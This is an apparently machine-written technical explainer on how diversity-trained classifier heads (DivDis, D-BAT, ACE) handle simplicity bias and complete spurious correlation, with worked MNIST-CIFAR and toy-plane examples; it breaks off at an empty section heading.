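# Simplicity bias in diverse classifier heads: why the second head often finds another low-level cue

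## How classifier heads are trained to disagree, and which cue the second one may pick

An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled pictures how to sort new ones. Those pictures do not always determine which rule it should learn. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier can get every training picture right by recognizing either the animal or the background. Only a picture such as a cow in a desert would distinguish the two rules, and the training set has none.

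One remedy is to train several classifiers on the same labels. Each classifier, called a *head*, may share most of its network with the others or have its own. The heads are trained to agree on the labeled pictures and disagree on new, unlabeled ones, in the hope that one will recognise animals and another backgrounds. A person can then choose between them, perhaps by labeling a single cow in a desert. Whether this works depends on what the later heads learn. In published tests, some of them learn to recognise the animal, or its equivalent. Others learn a second easy property of the picture, or a distorted version of the property the first head already uses.

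A *cue* is any property of the input that predicts the label in the training data. For example, a classifier could recognise cars by the body of the car or by the highway behind it (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The *intended concept* is the cue that the people who set the task want the classifier to use, and a *shortcut* is any other cue. The images don't show which cue is intended because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, humans define the task and the data do not contain it. Grass is a shortcut for a program that counts livestock, but it is the intended concept for one that maps pasture. Many shortcuts are also *low-level cues*, which a network can detect from local colour, texture or simple strokes without recognising any object.

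The cow and camel pictures show *complete correlation*, meaning that the shortcut and the intended concept agree on every labeled example. This is harder than the more familiar case in which a few cows stand on sand. In that case, one can find the pictures that a first classifier gets wrong and give them more weight when training another. Under complete correlation, the first classifier gets nothing wrong, so there are no errors to reweight. Real data can come close to this. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. An ordinary classifier can learn to detect the drain, and its accuracy then falls on untreated patients.

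Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts one network until its errors on the labeled data are small. When several cues fit the labels, the network tends to settle on whichever is easiest for it to learn, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which networks relied on the simplest cue alone, although a more complex one predicted the label just as well or better. In one of the paper's own datasets, the easy cue is whether a handwritten digit is a 0 or a 1, which the network can decide from the brightness of the middle pixels. Training a second network from a different random start does little to change which cue is learned, because the second network has the same bias.

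### Unlabeled pictures and the mix rate

Heads cannot disagree on the labeled pictures, where they all have to give the right answer. The methods in this field therefore need a second collection, the *unlabeled target data*, in which the cues sometimes point to different labels. Lee and colleagues describe its role by starting with every function whose training error is below some small threshold. That set is enormous, and the training data give no reason to prefer one member to another. They then treat two functions as the same if they give the same answers on every target picture, so comparing functions only requires comparing finite lists of answers. The target data therefore also determine which differences count. If two cues always point to the same label in the target pictures, training heads to disagree on those pictures cannot separate the cues.

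*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *mix rate* as the share of target pictures on which any two cues disagree. If 30 of every 100 target pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the mix rate is 0.3. At a mix rate of 0, the target data repeat the correlation in the training data. Two independent cues that each split the pictures evenly have a mix rate of 0.5, and at 1 the cues always disagree.

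Papers use different terms for the mix rate and related quantities. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a "spurious ratio", the share of pictures on which the shortcut and the true label agree. For two cues, this is one minus the mix rate. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues is a different quantity that describes the labeled data. With three or more cues, the mix rate is easy to misread because a picture counts towards it if any two cues disagree. Three independent, evenly split cues have a mix rate of 0.75, although each pair disagrees on only half of the pictures.

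### Three objectives

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is the method of Lee and colleagues. Its heads share a feature extractor, the large part of the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and each head is a small classifier on top. Training minimises a sum of three terms. The first is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving low probability to the correct label, and it applies to every head $f_i$ on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target data:

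$$L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the answer of head $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often the two heads give each combination of answers with how often they would if their answers were independent. To compute it, the program runs a batch of target pictures through both heads, multiplies their probabilities for each picture, and averages the products into a small table.

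Suppose two heads each answer "cow" half of the time. Their mutual information is zero if all four combinations of answers are equally common, and log 2, about 0.69, if the heads always agree or always contradict each other. Constant contradiction is deliberately treated the same as constant agreement, because a head that flips the background classifier's answer on every target picture disagrees as much as possible but still uses the same background cue. Requiring independence rules out this inverted copy, while requiring only disagreement would not.

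Independence has a loophole of its own. A head that calls every target picture a cow is independent of any other head, since its answer never varies. The third term closes the loophole by comparing each head's overall balance of answers on the target data with an expected balance $p(y)$, usually the one in the training labels:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

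The full objective is then

$$\sum_i L_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i),$$

with two weights that the user sets.

D-BAT, or Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, comes from Pagliardini and colleagues and proceeds one model at a time. The first model $h_1$ is the product of ordinary training. The second, a separate network, has to fit the labels and contradict the first on the target pictures. For two classes the penalty on a target picture $x$ is

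$$A_x(h_1,h_2)=-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99% sure of class 1. If the second is equally sure of class 1, the penalty is about 3.9. If it is undecided, the penalty is 0.69, and if it is 99% sure of class 0, the penalty drops to 0.02. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this counts against the training error. With more than two classes, D-BAT groups them into one model's predicted class and everything else, and applies the same formula.

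In D-BAT, Pagliardini and colleagues assume that the right classifier for the new pictures, though unknown, also fits the training data. The first model's error on the new pictures then cannot exceed its largest disagreement with some model that fits the training data. D-BAT tries to find this worst-case model, the one that disagrees most with the first, and keeps it as the second member of the ensemble.

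The third method, by Daniels and colleagues, is ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It trains its heads together and makes them disagree on part of the target data only. With two heads there are two ways to disagree: head one answers 0 and head two answers 1, or the reverse. For each way, ACE multiplies the two heads' probabilities to get the chance that a picture falls in that group, ranks the target pictures by it, and keeps the top $k$. It then trains both heads as if those disagreeing answers were the true labels:

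$$L_T=\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{x\in \mathrm{Top}_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\big]+\frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{x\in \mathrm{Top}_{10}}\big[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the given answer, and $\theta_1,\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two heads. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines $k$. With 64 target pictures in a batch and a lower bound of 0.5, split evenly between the two groups, each $k$ is 16. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first separate on the few pictures where they already differ most. They can agree on pictures outside the selection. Since ACE enlarges existing differences, small differences early in training presumably have considerable influence on which cues the heads learn.

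Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure to use in the loss, and give an example with points on a plane. Either a horizontal or a vertical dividing line fits the labeled points, and the unlabeled points lie only where those two lines give opposite answers. If the first model uses the horizontal line, the vertical line, which is the other cue, contradicts it on every unlabeled point. The mutual information between the two is therefore as high as it can be, so minimising it leads to a diagonal line that blends the two cues. The objection is correct for that example, but the example has a mix rate of 1.

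Daniels and colleagues call a loss *proper* if the correct set of cues minimizes it. For two completely correlated cues, the DivDis loss is proper only when the cues are independent on the target data, which for evenly split cues means a mix rate of 0.5. The D-BAT loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1. The ACE loss is proper whenever the user's lower bounds on the shares of the two disagreement groups do not exceed the true shares. In experiments with digits joined to photographs, accuracy fell as the mix rate moved away from these values.

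Daniels and colleagues acknowledge, though, that being proper is a weak guarantee. Ordinary training with no diversity term is also proper, since a correct pair of heads has zero error on the labels. But a pair of identical background classifiers also has zero error. A proper loss therefore allows the correct pair without singling it out, so something else has to favor that pair over the alternatives.

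### What "second head" means

The term "second head" is literal in D-BAT, which trains one model in the ordinary way and then trains another.

Joint training has no set order of heads. In a small test with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues followed both DivDis heads during training. The training error fell first, while both heads resembled the ordinary solution. Then the mutual information fell and the heads moved apart. Neither head is guaranteed to stay near the ordinary solution. When Pagliardini and colleagues trained both models at once with their own objective, neither kept the simplest boundary, and both were more complicated than the sequentially trained pair. They advise against joint training for this reason, because one can't know in advance that the simplest cue is wrong. In joint training, "second head" therefore means the head that differs from what ordinary training finds,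 and one has to measure the heads to identify it.

Sequential training has a weakness too. Daniels and colleagues point out that if two cues are about equally easy, the first model may use a mixture of both, and its boundary then splits the pictures on which the cues disagree. A second model trained to contradict that mixture will not necessarily rely on a single cue. Benoit and colleagues built a sequential version of DivDis, DivDis-Seq, to compare the two losses without differences in training order affecting the result.

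### Why the second head may take the next-easiest cue

These diversity terms depend only on the heads' predictions on target pictures. They don't measure whether a head relies on an animal, a background or a patch of colour. Any cue that fits the labels and produces sufficiently different predictions will lower the loss. If several cues qualify, the head learns the one that is easiest for the network to learn, and there is no particular reason why that should be the intended concept.

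For example, suppose each picture contains three cues: a handwritten digit, a colour and an object. In the training data, every class 0 picture has a 0, red and a car, and every class 1 picture has a 1, blue and a truck. In the target data, all eight combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the object is the intended concept, and that the digit is easiest for the network to learn, the colour is next and the object is hardest.

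If one head follows the digit and the other follows the colour, every term of the DivDis objective can reach zero. The cross-entropy can go to zero because both heads fit every label. The balance term is zero because each head predicts "class 1" on half of the target pictures, and the mutual information is zero because digit and colour are independent in the target data. The same is true of digit and object, and of colour and object, so the objective doesn't favour the pairs that include the object. If ease of learning breaks the tie, the heads learn digit and colour, and neither learns the object, even though the loss is at its minimum.

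The other two losses, ACE and D-BAT, do not fix this. With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE needs a quarter of the target pictures in each disagreement group. Pairing digit with colour meets this requirement exactly, and so does pairing digit with object. When D-BAT's first model follows the digit, colour and object each agree with it on half of the target pictures, so they incur the same penalty. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for a rule that gives the opposite of the digit's answer except where all three cues agree. That rule fits all the training data and contradicts the digit on six of the eight combinations, but it is not a concept anyone would have had in mind.

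A rule that uses only the digit, colour and object cues assigns a class to each of their eight combinations. The training data fix two of these assignments, leaving 64 possible rules. Nine of them predict each class equally often and are statistically independent of the digit, so any of the nine would perfectly satisfy DivDis as the partner of a digit head. Two of the nine use colour alone or object alone, and the other seven combine cues. For example, one follows the colour when the digit is 0 and the object when the digit is 1, and another predicts class 1 whenever an odd number of the three cues point to class 1.

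Benoit and colleagues prove a much stronger result of this kind. Suppose the heads can represent any labeling of the target pictures, as large networks roughly can. Then for $N$ target pictures there can be $2N-1$ heads, no two of which agree on more than half of the pictures, and none of which has an accuracy above 50%. The proof uses the Hadamard code from coding theory, which supplies $2N$ strings of $N$ bits such that any two differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string can make one string match the true labels without changing the distances between strings, so each of the other $2N-1$ is wrong on at least half of the pictures. With 1,024 target pictures, this gives 2,047 heads that are as diverse as the objective requires but no more accurate than guessing.

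Real heads do better than this because gradient descent picks rules that suit the network, not rules at random. Benoit and colleagues found that the second hypotheses of both DivDis and D-BAT are ones that networks learn consistently. They measured this by how often two networks with different starting weights agree after training on the same labeling. Simplicity bias keeps the heads away from the thousands of meaningless labelings, and the approach would be hopeless without it, but it also makes them learn the colour before the object.

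A head can disagree without using a new cue. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the target pictures look different from the labeled ones, a network may learn to tell the two sets apart and change its answers on the target pictures. They consider this more likely for large networks, and used much smaller values of $\alpha$ for those. Across their experiments, $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to one millionth. Daniels and colleagues list a similar limitation for ACE, whose heads may disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still fit the labels.

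Sharing a feature extractor between the heads may add to the problem. If the easy cue shapes the extractor first, the extractor may not represent a hard cue that the second head could use. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an older method that freezes the extractor before making its heads diverge. The objection is weaker for DivDis, which keeps training the extractor while the heads separate.

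### Why the intended concept may turn up anyway

Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues know about simplicity bias but are more hopeful about its effects. Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis can cope even if some explanations are much harder to learn than others, because only one head can learn the easiest explanation and the rest have to learn different ones. Pagliardini and colleagues say they do not aim for complex cues as such. They want a diverse set of simple hypotheses, and expect the best one to lie "somewhere within the top-k simplest hypotheses".

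Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model learns the other cue in an idealised case with exactly two cues. Each picture has a colour $C$, a shape $S$ and a label $Y$, each of them 0 or 1, and all three are equal in the training data. The first model follows the colour. The target data contain only the two combinations of colour and shape that the training data lack, in equal numbers. On a picture with $C=1$ and $S=0$, the first model answers 1, so the penalty is lowest if the second model answers 0. On a picture with $C=0$ and $S=1$, the penalty is lowest if the second model answers 1. The training data determine its answers for the other two combinations, so its answer equals $S$ in all four cases.

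The proof works because shape is the only cue left once colour is unavailable. It does not matter how hard shape is to learn, provided that the network can learn it. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that difficulty does not matter in their experiment with points on a plane. They added noise to one of the two coordinates, so that the correct dividing line was harder to learn and could no longer fit the training data perfectly. DivDis still recovered both lines. They also trained 20 linear heads on the version without noise, and together the heads spanned the whole range of lines that fit the labels. However, a plane allows only a few kinds of straight line, so these results may not carry over to photographs.

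The two arguments share a mechanism, in which heads learn the easiest cues first, but differ on how many cues are easier than the intended concept. Two heads are enough if the object is the second-easiest cue, but if a colour is also easier than the object, they miss the object and a third would be useful. Even then, the loss alone doesn't guarantee that three heads will find the object, because the digit, the colour and the odd-number rule are also pairwise independent. Simplicity bias should favour the object over the odd-number rule. The rule requires the network to read the object and two other cues, so it should be harder to learn than the object alone.

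The choice of target data can also change which cue the second head picks. If the colour follows the digit in every target picture, a colour head and a digit head give the same answers there, so the second head can't use colour to differ from a digit head. The object then becomes the easiest way to differ. But choosing such data requires already knowing that colour is a problem. The choice of data can also fail to help. If colour and object always match each other in the target pictures and both oppose the digit, a second head gets the same score using either one, so it again picks whichever is easier to learn.

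We therefore need experiments to find out how many usable cues a given set of pictures contains and in what order a given network learns them, since neither can be inferred from the loss.

### How to tell which cue a head uses

The most direct method is to relabel. Build test pictures in which the cues vary independently, label them once by the digit, once by the colour and once by the object, and compute the head's accuracy against each set of labels. Lee and colleagues do this for collages of four small images, and Daniels and colleagues also score their heads against both the intended concept and the shortcut. For the example with three cues, simple counting gives the profile that each kind of head would have:

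| Rule that the head follows | Accuracy on digit labels | Accuracy on colour labels | Accuracy on object labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Object | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority of the three cues | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour if the digit is 0, object if it is 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Opposite of the digit, unless all three cues agree | 25% | 75% | 75% |
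| Class 1 if an odd number of cues point to class 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A head's accuracy on one cue is hard to interpret without the rest of its row. A head that scores 75% on the object labels looks as if it has half-learned the object, but three quite different rules produce that score. Published results may not include the whole row. For their collages, Lee and colleagues report the best accuracy that any head reaches on each cue, which shows whether the set of heads has found a cue but not what each head is doing.

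Another method is to randomise one cue and measure the accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues use pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9. They test each model on ordinary pictures, where both digits match the label, and on randomised ones, where the top digit is random and only the bottom one carries the label. Their first D-BAT model did well only on the ordinary pictures, and the second did well on both kinds. Heads trained with a rival method, which makes their gradients point in different directions, either lost accuracy on the ordinary pictures or gained very little on the randomised ones. This test identifies the cue only because the pictures have two parts. In a photograph of an animal, good accuracy with a randomised background shows that the head doesn't need the background, but it might still be using the animal's shape, colour or fur.

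One can also edit photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest changing the background, deleting or replacing the object, or mixing objects and backgrounds from different classes. A classifier that depends on the background will do poorly when the background doesn't match the object.

Heat maps need no new test pictures. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of a picture that matter most to a prediction, on one labeled picture made of a digit and a photograph. Their two DivDis heads gave the same answer for this picture, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other. A heat map can distinguish cues in different places, but not cues that share a location. If the bright region covers a truck, the head may have recognised the truck or just the colour of its paint.

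A low score on the intended concept is hard to interpret. If a second head gets 55% on the object labels, where guessing would give 50%, it may follow the colour, follow one of the combinations in the table, or have learned to tell target pictures from labeled ones. It may even use the object but classify it poorly, since photographs are harder to classify than digits. A fair comparison therefore needs the accuracy of a similar network trained on data in which the object was the only cue. Lee and colleagues list such a ceiling next to their collage results. Showing that a head relies on texture or colour requires testing it on pictures in which that cue varies separately from everything else, but many studies report only the accuracy.

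## Digits joined to photographs: the MNIST-CIFAR test

The simplest experiment of this kind uses pictures with two known cues in separate places. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits from MNIST to small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Every picture in the first class pairs a 0 with a car, and every picture in the second pairs a 1 with a truck. The training set has 50,000 pictures and the test set has 10,000.

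The digit and the type of vehicle are perfectly correlated in the training pictures, so a network can classify them all correctly by reading the digit or by telling cars from trucks. Later studies treat the photograph as the intended concept and the digit as the shortcut. This choice is a convention, since the digit would be the intended concept in a task such as sorting envelopes by postcode.

To test which half a network uses, Shah and colleagues randomise one half at a time. They replace the digit in each test picture with a randomly drawn one and keep the photograph and label. The new digit belongs to the wrong class about half the time. They then do the same with the photographs. A network that uses only the digit should drop to 50% accuracy in the first test and lose no accuracy in the second. They also compare the network's raw scores before and after the change, which is a stricter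 check than accuracy because a photograph could shift the scores slightly without changing any answers.

Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) reached 100% accuracy on ordinary digit-photograph pairs, but all relied on the digit alone. Replacing the photographs left the distribution of scores essentially the same. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the car and truck photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

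A network may rely on a simple cue even when this lowers its accuracy, so the digit's slightly higher reliability may not explain why the networks used it. Shah and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible. Each data point had 50 coordinates. A single threshold on the simple coordinate gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 coordinates predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a classifier needed six thresholds. The networks used only the simple coordinate and got about 95% of the test points right. When they were trained without that coordinate, the same networks learned the banded ones and got every test point right.

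Training several networks from different random starts didn't help, because every network still relied on the simplest cue. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the randomisation test and finds the same effect, with 48.05% accuracy for random digits and 99.85% for random photographs. Adding a penalty that favours simpler functions changed neither number by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, as expected, since the digit is already the simple option.

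### One head for each half

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of pictures to test DivDis with two heads. Their labeled data contained only the two usual combinations, a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. We call these pictures *matched*, and a 0 with a truck or a 1 with a car *mismatched*. In the unlabeled target data, they combined digits and photographs with no correlation, so half of the pictures were mismatched and the mix rate was 0.5. They then measured accuracy on the photograph.

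Ordinary training scored about 50%, as did JTT and Group DRO, two methods that give extra weight to the labeled examples or groups on which a classifier does badly. The better DivDis head scored over 75%. Lee and colleagues could identify that head with a single label, because one picture with a mismatched digit and photograph is enough to tell a digit head from a photograph head.

Lee and colleagues also varied the "mix ratio" of the *labeled* data, while keeping the mix rate of the target data at 0.5. At a mix ratio of 0, all the labeled pictures are matched. At 1, the labeled pictures have the same distribution as the target pictures, so half of them are mismatched. As the mix ratio rises, ordinary training catches up with DivDis, because the mismatched labeled pictures are evidence that the digit is unreliable. The relevant result for complete correlation is therefore the one at a mix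 ratio of 0.

A score just above 75% needs some care. The labels determine the right answer for the two matched combinations and leave the two mismatched ones open, so exactly four rules based on the digit and the photograph fit the labels:

| Rule | Accuracy on photograph labels | Accuracy on digit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 50% | 100% |
| Follow the photograph | 100% | 50% |
| Second class only if both cues point to it | 75% | 75% |
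| Second class if either cue points to it | 75% | 75% |

These figures assume that the head reads both halves perfectly and that half of the test pictures are mismatched. A head that scores 75% on the photograph labels could be a mediocre classifier of cars and trucks, or it could be combining the digit and the photograph by one of the last two rules. Its accuracy on the digit labels would show which, since a mediocre vehicle classifier would score 50% and a head that combines the cues would score 75%.

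There are two other reasons to think that the second head does use the photograph in this case. First, in the heat maps described earlier, one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, whereas a head that combined the cues should respond to both halves. Lee and colleagues made the same maps for six more randomly chosen pictures and found the two heads just as easy to tell apart. The second reason comes from the DivDis objective. If the first head follows the digit, a second head that follows the "both" or "either" rule has a mutual information of about 0.22 with it and gives unbalanced answers. A head that follows the photograph has a mutual information of zero and gives balanced answers, so it scores better on the objective.

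### Why the test is a favourable one

In the earlier example with three cues, a digit head had nine perfect partners under DivDis. With one digit and one photograph, four rules fit the labels, and only the photograph rule is a perfect partner. The design therefore has hardly any other easy cue that simplicity bias could lead the second head to. The digit half also has no colour or background, so once the first head has used the digit's shape, little else in that half predicts the label.

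The photograph is a much harder cue than the digit, and ordinary training never learned it, so the second head's success counts in DivDis's favor. But the result mostly concerns the case in which there are two cues and the intended concept is the harder one. The D-BAT proof described earlier covers the same case.

The test also treats the whole photograph as one cue. Cars and trucks differ in outline, but they may also differ in typical colour, in how much of the frame they fill, and in what surrounds them. A head could reach 75% using any of these differences. Randomisation tests and heat maps can't distinguish between them because they show only which half of the joined image a head uses.

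Pagliardini and colleagues ran a similar test with D-BAT. The better of their two models scored 73.3% on the photograph, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. The score fell to 58.0% when the photographs in the target data came from other CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and cats, and included no cars or trucks. When the researchers replaced the vehicles with coats and dresses from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, D-BAT scored 94.8% with coats and dresses in the target data and 89.0% with other clothes.

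The drop with frogs and cats makes sense, because a car-or-truck classifier has no right answer for a frog, so there is no reason for its answers to disagree with the digit head's. If the digits and animals are paired at random, a head that uses only the photograph will agree with the digit head about half the time. To disagree more often, it would have to use the digit and reverse the answer whenever the photograph shows an animal. It's somewhat surprising that D-BAT still worked so well with clothes. Perhaps the features that separate coats from dresses also vary among shirts and trousers, so the second model could learn something useful from them.

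### What happens when the mix rate changes

In DivDis's test, exactly half of the target pictures were mismatched. In practice, someone collecting unlabeled photographs can't arrange this, because counting the mismatched ones requires knowing both cues. Benoit and colleagues therefore varied the share of mismatched pictures (the mix rate) and kept everything else the same.

Benoit and colleagues started with equal numbers of 0s and 1s and of cars and trucks. They paired a chosen share of the digits and photographs as in the labeled data and the rest the other way round. They then trained D-BAT, DivDis and DivDis-Seq, the sequential version of DivDis, on the result, using LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Half the test pictures were matched and half were mismatched, and their labels followed the photograph. They reported the accuracy of the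 best head, so a low score means that no head learned the photograph well, rather than that the wrong head was chosen.

DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT did best at 1.0, where every target picture is mismatched. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other mix rates. Below 0.5, the accuracy of every method fell steadily, approaching 50% as the mix rate approached zero, where the target pictures can't be used to tell the two cues apart.

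Benoit and colleagues tuned the weight of the diversity term separately for each mix rate, using labeled validation pictures that a real user would not have, but D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1.0 and DivDis at 0.5. Training more heads did not make up for the loss either. They found the same pattern with coats and dresses in place of vehicles, and with photographs of faces, which a later section covers.

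This makes the MNIST-CIFAR scores hard to generalise. Lee and colleagues happened to use the best possible mix rate for DivDis. DivDis would have done considerably worse if every picture in the target data had been mismatched, even though such data might seem even better for separating two cues.

### Why each method has its own best mix rate

The table below shows why by comparing possible partners for a head that follows the digit. It gives the mutual information, which DivDis minimises, and the average D-BAT penalty, which D-BAT minimises. The mutual information values are for heads that are completely certain of their answers. The penalties are for heads that are 99% certain, because the penalty would be infinite if two completely certain heads agreed on even one picture. The "blend" follows the digit on half of the mismatched pictures and the photograph on the other half, and predicts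 each class equally often.

| Partner of the digit head | Fits the labels | Mutual information, mix rate 0.5 | Mutual information, mix rate 1.0 | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 0.5 | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | 0 | 0.69 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| Blend | Yes | 0.13 | 0 | 2.95 | 1.97 |
| Inverted digit | No | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Copy of the digit head | Yes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.92 | 3.92 |

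At a mix rate of 0.5, the digit and the photograph are independent, so DivDis favours a second head that uses the photograph. With D-BAT, the loss is 3.92 for each picture on which the heads agree and 0.02 for each on which they disagree, so that head's average loss is 1.97. A second head that inverts the digit has an average loss of only 0.02.

At a mix rate of 1.0, the digit and the photograph contradict each other on every target picture. This is ideal for D-BAT, because the photograph and the inverted digit have the same low penalty, but the inverted digit gets every labeled picture wrong. For DivDis, the photograph has the highest possible mutual information with the digit, while the blend has none.

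### The same result with points on a plane

Benoit and colleagues prove a version of this for points in a square. The intended cue is whether a point lies to the left or right of the centre, so the correct boundary is a vertical line. The shortcut is whether the point lies above or below the centre, so its boundary is a horizontal line. All the labeled points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where both boundaries assign the same labels. The boundaries assign opposite labels in the other two quarters, so points there correspond to the mismatched pictures.

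The classifiers in this example are straight lines through the centre, and $\beta$ is the angle between the line and the horizontal. The shortcut is at 0° and the intended cue is at 90°. At 180° the line is horizontal again but its two classes are swapped, which gives the inverted shortcut. Benoit and colleagues assume that the first classifier learns the shortcut and ask what the second one learns.

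For DivDis-Seq, the second line must classify the labeled points correctly, assign half of the target points to each class, and agree with the shortcut on half of the target points. At a mix rate of 1.0, all the target points lie in the upper right and lower left quarters. The line must cut both quarters in half to agree with the shortcut on exactly half of these points, so it runs along the 45° diagonal, which Pagliardini and colleagues used in their objection to mutual information. At lower mix rates, some target points lie in the labeled quarters, where the second line already has to agree with the shortcut. It can then agree less often in the other two quarters, so it turns towards the vertical.

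The exact angle follows from an area calculation. Take the upper half of the square and let $m$ be the mix rate. If the upper right quarter has an area of 1, the target points spread evenly over that quarter and a neighbouring strip of the upper left quarter with an area of $(1-m)/m$. The total area is $1/m$. The second line agrees with the shortcut on the whole strip, and also on a triangle in the upper right quarter, between the line and the vertical. The triangle has a height of 1 and a width of $\cot\beta$, so its area is $\tfrac12\cot\beta$. Agreement on half of the target points requires

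$$\frac{1-m}{m}+\frac{\cot\beta}{2}=\frac{1}{2m},$$

which gives

$$\beta(m)=90^\circ-\arctan\!\left(2-\frac1m\right)\qquad\text{for } 0.5\le m\le 1.$$

Benoit and colleagues write the same formula in terms of the spurious ratio, $1-m$. At a mix rate of 0.5, the angle is 90° and the second classifier uses only the intended cue. The angle is about 56° at 0.75 and 45° at 1.0.

These angles also determine the accuracy. On points spread evenly over the whole square, the 90° line gets every intended label right, the 56° line gets about 83% right, and the diagonal gets 75% right. The diagonal also gets 75% of the *shortcut* labels right, so it uses the two cues equally. The equivalent for the pictures would be a head that labels some mismatched pictures by the digit and others by the photograph, for example using the digit when it is clearly written and the vehicle when it is not. Such a head would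 have learned something about vehicles and would be 25 points more accurate than one from ordinary training, but it would still classify some pictures by the digit instead of the vehicle.

D-BAT, by contrast, finds the intended cue at a mix rate of 1.0. Every line from the vertical at 90° round to the inverted shortcut at 180° then contradicts the shortcut on every target point, but only the vertical line also fits all the labels. At a mix rate of 0.5, half of the target points lie in the labeled quarters, where fitting the labels means agreeing with the shortcut and so increases the penalty. If both classifiers are completely certain, agreement on a single target point makes the penalty infinite. The penalty then outweighs the labels, and D-BAT chooses the inverted shortcut at 180°. In theory this happens at any mix rate below 1.0. But when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers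 with 500 labeled points and 5,000 target points, the line turned gradually from 90° towards 180° as the mix rate fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

An inverted head is easy to recognise from its accuracy. It gets every labeled example wrong, although it was supposed to fit them. On balanced test data it scores 50% on the intended labels, the same as random guessing, but 0% on the shortcut labels, where guessing would score about 50%.

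Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small neural network that could learn curved boundaries. D-BAT found the intended boundary only at a mix rate of 1.0, and it misclassified labeled points at 0.75 and 0.5. DivDis-Seq found the intended boundary only at 0.5. Benoit and colleagues have no proof for ordinary DivDis because its two heads change together. In their experiments with straight boundaries, DivDis recovered both cues at 0.5 and missed the intended cue at 1.0.

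### How much the weight of the penalty matters

The weight $\alpha$ decides whether D-BAT's penalty can override the labels, and a short calculation shows roughly where this happens. Suppose that the first model is certain of the digit. Let $q$ be the probability that the second model gives to the correct label of a matched picture. Matched pictures make up all of the labeled data and a share $1-m$ of the target data, so their contribution to the loss is

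$$-\log q-\alpha(1-m)\log(1-q).$$

This is smallest at $q=1/(1+\alpha(1-m))$. The second model therefore classifies matched pictures correctly only if $\alpha(1-m)$ is below 1. At a mix rate of 0.5, $\alpha$ has to be below 2.

Benoit and colleagues used a default $\alpha$ of 5 for D-BAT. At a mix rate of 0.5, this makes $q$ about 0.29, so the second model gets matched pictures wrong and becomes an inverted digit head. With an $\alpha$ of 1, $q$ would be two thirds, and the second model would still get matched pictures right. A lower $\alpha$ may explain how Pagliardini and colleagues reached 73.3%. They describe their test pictures as having a random digit and used the same kind of pictures as target data, which implies a mix rate of 0.5.

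A small $\alpha$ did not solve the problem in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, and D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1.0 when they chose the best weight each time. A small weight prevents the inversion, but it is probably also too weak to make the network learn a hard cue when it already has an easy one. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the network can learn the photograph as easily as the digit.

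### Changing the network

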